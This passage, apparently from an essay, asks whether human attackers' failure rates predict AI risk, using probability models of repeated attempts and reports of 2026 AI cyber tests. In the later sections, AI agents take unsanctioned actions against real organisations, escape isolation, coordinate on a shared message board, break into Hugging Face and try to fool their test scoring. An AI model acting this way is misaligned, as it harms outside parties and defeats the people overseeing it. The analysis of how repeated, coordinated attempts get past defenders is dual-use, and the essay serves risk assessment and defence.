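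Simple thresholds are also harder to dispute. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to find failures that make the danger look small, and it can do so easily by choosing which attempts to count. There is less to argue about if the rule is that strong protections begin once a model significantly helps a science graduate, although people could still disagree about what "significantly" means.

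Such thresholds are cautious only under certain conditions. A threshold based on helping novices is cautious if most novices would fail even with the model's help. One based on replacing world-leading specialists is cautious only if nobody less skilled could do the job. If competent scientists succeed one time in twenty, a model that matches them is already dangerous, and the threshold takes effect too late. Estimating that success rate would require records of people below the top level, and most of those records would be of failures.

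A threshold without a base rate also doesn't show how much a precaution helps. Murray and colleagues point out that a company can't say how far its safeguards reduce a risk it hasn't measured. A developer could use a simple threshold to decide when to act and the record of failures to decide what to protect. For example, if most groups that tried to make biological weapons failed because they couldn't get a dangerous strain, controls on who can buy pathogens or order synthetic DNA deserve at least as much attention as a model's answers about laboratory technique.

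## Do human failure rates carry over to AI systems?

A coup plotter who fails is often dead, in prison or in exile within days, so his chance of success per attempt is close to his chance of ever succeeding. An AI system that fails might be able to try again a minute later. The failures of conquerors, plotters and hackers are therefore reassuring about AI only if an AI system would get just a few tries, or if more tries wouldn't help it.

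### When one success is enough

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. For any small probability p, the number of attempts needed is about 0.69 ÷ p, so an attacker with a 0.1% chance needs about 690. No human attacker could raise that many armies, but a developer can run 690 copies of a program in an afternoon.

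Repeated attempts lower the capability threshold a long way. The table uses the S-shaped success curve from the first section.

| Independent attempts | Capability needed for a 10% chance of at least one success | Capability needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 70 |
| 10 | 24 | 44 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 |

A near-novice who makes a hundred attempts is as likely to succeed as a middling attacker who makes one. The extra attempts make that single actor more dangerous. Having more people try also lowers the skill level of the least capable attacker who succeeds, but it doesn't make any individual more dangerous.

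Analysts still need data on failed attempts to estimate p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Given the objection, though, they should compare the cost of a precaution with the chance that at least one attempt in the series succeeds, rather than with the base rate per attempt.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, the series continues after each failure, and p stays the same. One success is enough only if nobody can undo it, and the Soviet coup plotters of 1991, for example, lost power after three days.

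### Attempts that fail together

Copies of one AI model are likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose that in half of the possible circumstances the target has a defense that the model can never get past, and that in the other half each try has a 2% chance. The first try still has a 1% chance overall. But the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

With independent tries it would be 63%. No number of tries can raise it above 50%, because half the time success is impossible.

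Failures are also more informative when attempts are linked like this. After 100 failures, the probability that the target has the unbeatable defense has risen from 50% to 88%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success would still be 1%.

Links between attempts can help or harm defenders. The expected number of successes in 100 tries is one whether or not the attempts are linked, so if linked attempts more often produce no successes, the successes that do occur must come in larger groups. A government that has to survive a hundred attempts on its capital benefits from the higher chance of no successes. But if the targets are a thousand companies that use the same software, a method that works against one may work against most of the others on the same day.

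An attacker can also make its attempts less alike by using several different models or by telling each copy to try something different.

### Failures that end the series

A failed attempt can alert the target, use up money or lead to an arrest. If s is the chance that a failure ends the series, then

chance of eventual success = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − s))

If an attacker has a 1% chance of success per try and a 20% chance of being stopped after each failure, their overall chance of success is about 5%, because they get fewer than five tries on average.

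| Chance that a failure ends the series | Chance of eventual success at 1% per try |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% |

When p and s are both small, the result is close to p ÷ (p + s). A defender who can't make attacks harder can still greatly reduce the total risk by noticing failures and acting on them. But if s drops from 20% to 1%, the risk rises tenfold even though the attacker is no more capable.

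Most coup plotters are near the bottom of this table. Pizarro was higher up, since he survived two failed voyages and could sail again.

The chance per try can also change as the series goes on, depending largely on which side learns more from each failure and how quickly. Suppose the chance starts at 1% and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise it by a tenth, to 1.1% and then 1.21%. Over twenty tries, the chance of at least one success is 44%, compared with 18% if the attacker learns nothing. If the defenders instead halve the attacker's chance after each failure, the total is only about 2%, even with unlimited tries.

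### Success rates on simulated networks

Tests of AI models can supply the total number of attempts, which histories of hacking lack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and records how often a model takes them over.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
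| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. At that 30% success rate, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

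A real attacker couldn't count on that, because the test removed the risk of being stopped (s = 0 in the formula above). The range had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. The model also started with network access, so the results leave out attackers who never gain it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version succeeded in six of ten runs, twice the older version's rate. With so few runs, two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of progress.

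Zero Energy is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs. The earlier calculation for repeated failures also works for repeated successes, and it puts the model's chance of success per run at 78% or more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run cost $168, so a hundred runs would cost about $17,000.

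For GPT-6 Astra, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success in "every completed run". This differs slightly from a success rate over all runs, because it leaves out runs that stopped early instead of counting them as failures.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

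AISI, on the other hand, calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both statements are reasonable. Better tools or a larger budget could only improve the models' performance on this network, but the test doesn't set a minimum for their success against an actively defended one.

A failure rate measured on one AI model may be useless for predicting how often its successor will fail. On Zero Energy, one model failed every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, never failed. Coups from the whole period can be pooled because generals in 2010 were not much more capable than generals in 1950, but treating the failures of AI systems the same way could be misleading.

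### Runs that went beyond the task

In another AISI test, AI agents sometimes attempted something harmful without being told to. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across 10 of the runs.

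| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These percentages show how often agents made an attempt, not how often they succeeded. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but adds that several attempts narrowly failed and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

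Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind, so the actions were not independent attempts. Nineteen independent failures would put the upper limit on the chance of success at about 15% per attempt, but if there were only three separate efforts, the limit would be 63%.

The 8% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That explains only part of the behavior, since agents also went beyond their task when the instructions were correct. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such actions are in other settings.

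The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The failed attempts did lead AISI to stop this series, but only after three days. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its testing.

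### The attack on Hugging Face

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

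A few percent of all the agents launched took part in the attack. But among the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part. An analyst who assumed that each agent decided independently, with a few percent chance of attacking, would have considered an attack by hundreds of them practically impossible. The agents ran on only two models and read the same messages, so once a few had started, nearly all the others on the board followed.

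They also shared what they learned, so when one agent found a weakness, others reproduced it and built on it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Pizarro got advice from Cortés, but most human attackers learn much less from one another's failures, and much more slowly.

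Whether the attack on Hugging Face succeeded depends on the goal. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and got administrator-level access to part of its systems. But they were looking for a general way to fool the automatic scoring of their test, and had not found one by 13 July, the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. OpenAI's summary also mentions various unsuccessful attacks but doesn't give their number, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

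OpenAI's dates show how little the earlier attempts did to stop the series:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to get unauthorized internet access and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided that they didn't need to stop the test, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes.
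- On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. It resumed testing two days later, and agents had found another way onto the internet by 9 July.
- On 20 July, a week after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI stopped the tests.

Anyone who assumed a 20% chance of a shutdown after each failure would have greatly underestimated the risk. The series ended only after the agents broke into another company.

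The setting was unusual. The agents worked inside OpenAI's network without the safeguards it uses in its products, and some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The case is also subject to survivorship bias, because investigators studied this series of tests in such detail only after agents had broken out of it.

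### Which human failures would an AI system share?

An analyst who wants to apply a human failure rate to an AI system should ask why the people failed. Soto's men lost a war in unfamiliar country, and many of Narváez's men starved. Junior officers gave up when senior ones confronted them. An AI system can't starve, and it may have less to fear from failure than a lieutenant does. Human success rates that count failures of this kind are therefore too low for an AI system.

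Other human failures, such as betrayal, would be more common for an AI system. The Bangladesh Bank hackers relied on accomplices in Manila. An AI system would have to recruit such people remotely, and each of them could inform on it. It would need thousands of them to take and hold a city.

More tries help only with the stages that an attacker can repeat. If an AI system helped the weak groups in the invented pool of 40 rehearse taking the capital until that stage was certain to succeed, their overall success rate would rise only from 5% to about 8%, because most of them would still fail to win over the army. Attempts to win over an army are public, and officers who have watched one fail will be harder to persuade the next time.

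An attacker can repeat more stages of a hack in private than of a coup. This is a reason to trust records of coups more than records of hacks as a guide to what AI systems could do. A human intruder's 10% chance of getting into an organization may be little help in predicting whether an AI system will get in if it can try every week for a few hundred dollars.

Defenses also change, often because of the attacks that analysts use as benchmarks. After the Bangladesh theft, SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, required its members to adopt a set of security controls. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had exploited. Past success rates therefore tend to be too high for anyone who tries the same method again. An AI system that finds new methods is less affected by these changes, and defenders have less time to respond. Haigh now advises organizations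 to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

An AI system might wait for a good moment, as coup plotters do, and it could be better or worse placed to do so. It wouldn't age, but its developer may replace it with a newer model within months, a deadline that few generals face.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that human failure rates overstate how often AI systems would fail at breaking into computer networks. Attempts take little effort, agents can share what they learn, and in the Hugging Face case the people in charge were slow to stop the attempts. This evidence doesn't cover winning over an army or governing a country. Human failure rates are still the best available starting point for those stages, and an AI system without a body or an official position could easily do worse than the people in the records.

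### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some events can't appear in any historical record because they would have killed everyone who could have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this gap the anthropic shadow. They argue that people who use the past to estimate the risk of such events will underestimate it, since every observer must look back on a history in which life survived. For events certain to cause extinction, they think estimates based on history deserve no confidence.

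The anthropic shadow would create survivorship bias in the opposite direction by hiding the attackers who succeeded completely, whereas a book about conquerors leaves out those who failed.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. He considers events that each have a 10% chance of ending life on Earth, and two theories about how often such events happen that seem equally likely at first.

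| What happens in a century | If events occur in 10% of centuries | If events occur in 50% of centuries |
|---|---|---|
| No event | 90% | 50% |
| An event that life survives | 9% | 45% |
| An event that ends life | 1% | 5% |

Ćirković and his colleagues are right that survivors see too few events. Among centuries that leave observers, the share with an event is 9 ÷ 99, or 9.1%, under the first theory and 45 ÷ 95, or 47.4%, under the second, both below the true rates. But survival is also evidence, and it slightly favors the first theory, that events are rare, by 99 to 95.

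These two effects cancel out. Someone who knows that an event happened and that life survived should favor the 50% theory by 45 to 9, or five to one. The ratio would also be five to one, 50 to 10, if the events were harmless. If no event happened, she should favor the 10% theory by 90 to 50, whether or not such events are harmless. So she can use the historical rate without correcting it.

Thomas argues that survival can be evidence even though nobody could have observed anything else, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could easily have had different evidence. A well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie supports him. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he still has excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

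The argument is less secure if the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets. Some of them would have survivors no matter how common catastrophes were, and philosophers disagree about whether our own survival would still be evidence that catastrophes are rare.

Analysts of AI threats can mostly leave that dispute aside. Conquests, coups and hacks leave plenty of observers, so the shadow can't distort their base rates. It could affect only the record of attempts whose success would kill everyone, and for AI that record is too short to be reassuring anyway. Even ignoring the shadow, ten years without such a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above about 26%.

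Kokotajlo described a related worry in a comment on his own post. He vaguely suspected that the conquistadors had simply been lucky and that some anthropic selection effect explained their luck. He compared this idea to a conspiracy theory and didn't find it plausible, although the conquistadors do seem remarkably lucky in the histories.

He was right to doubt this effect, which would require people like us to be much more likely to exist in a world where Cortés and Pizarro won. Perhaps their victories changed the world economy in ways that led to more people, or to people who worry about AI. But if both men had died on the beach, historians would still have existed, and they would have written about whichever other commanders had been luckiest. Ordinary survivorship bias explains why famous conquerors look lucky, and it requires only that readers prefer books about winners.
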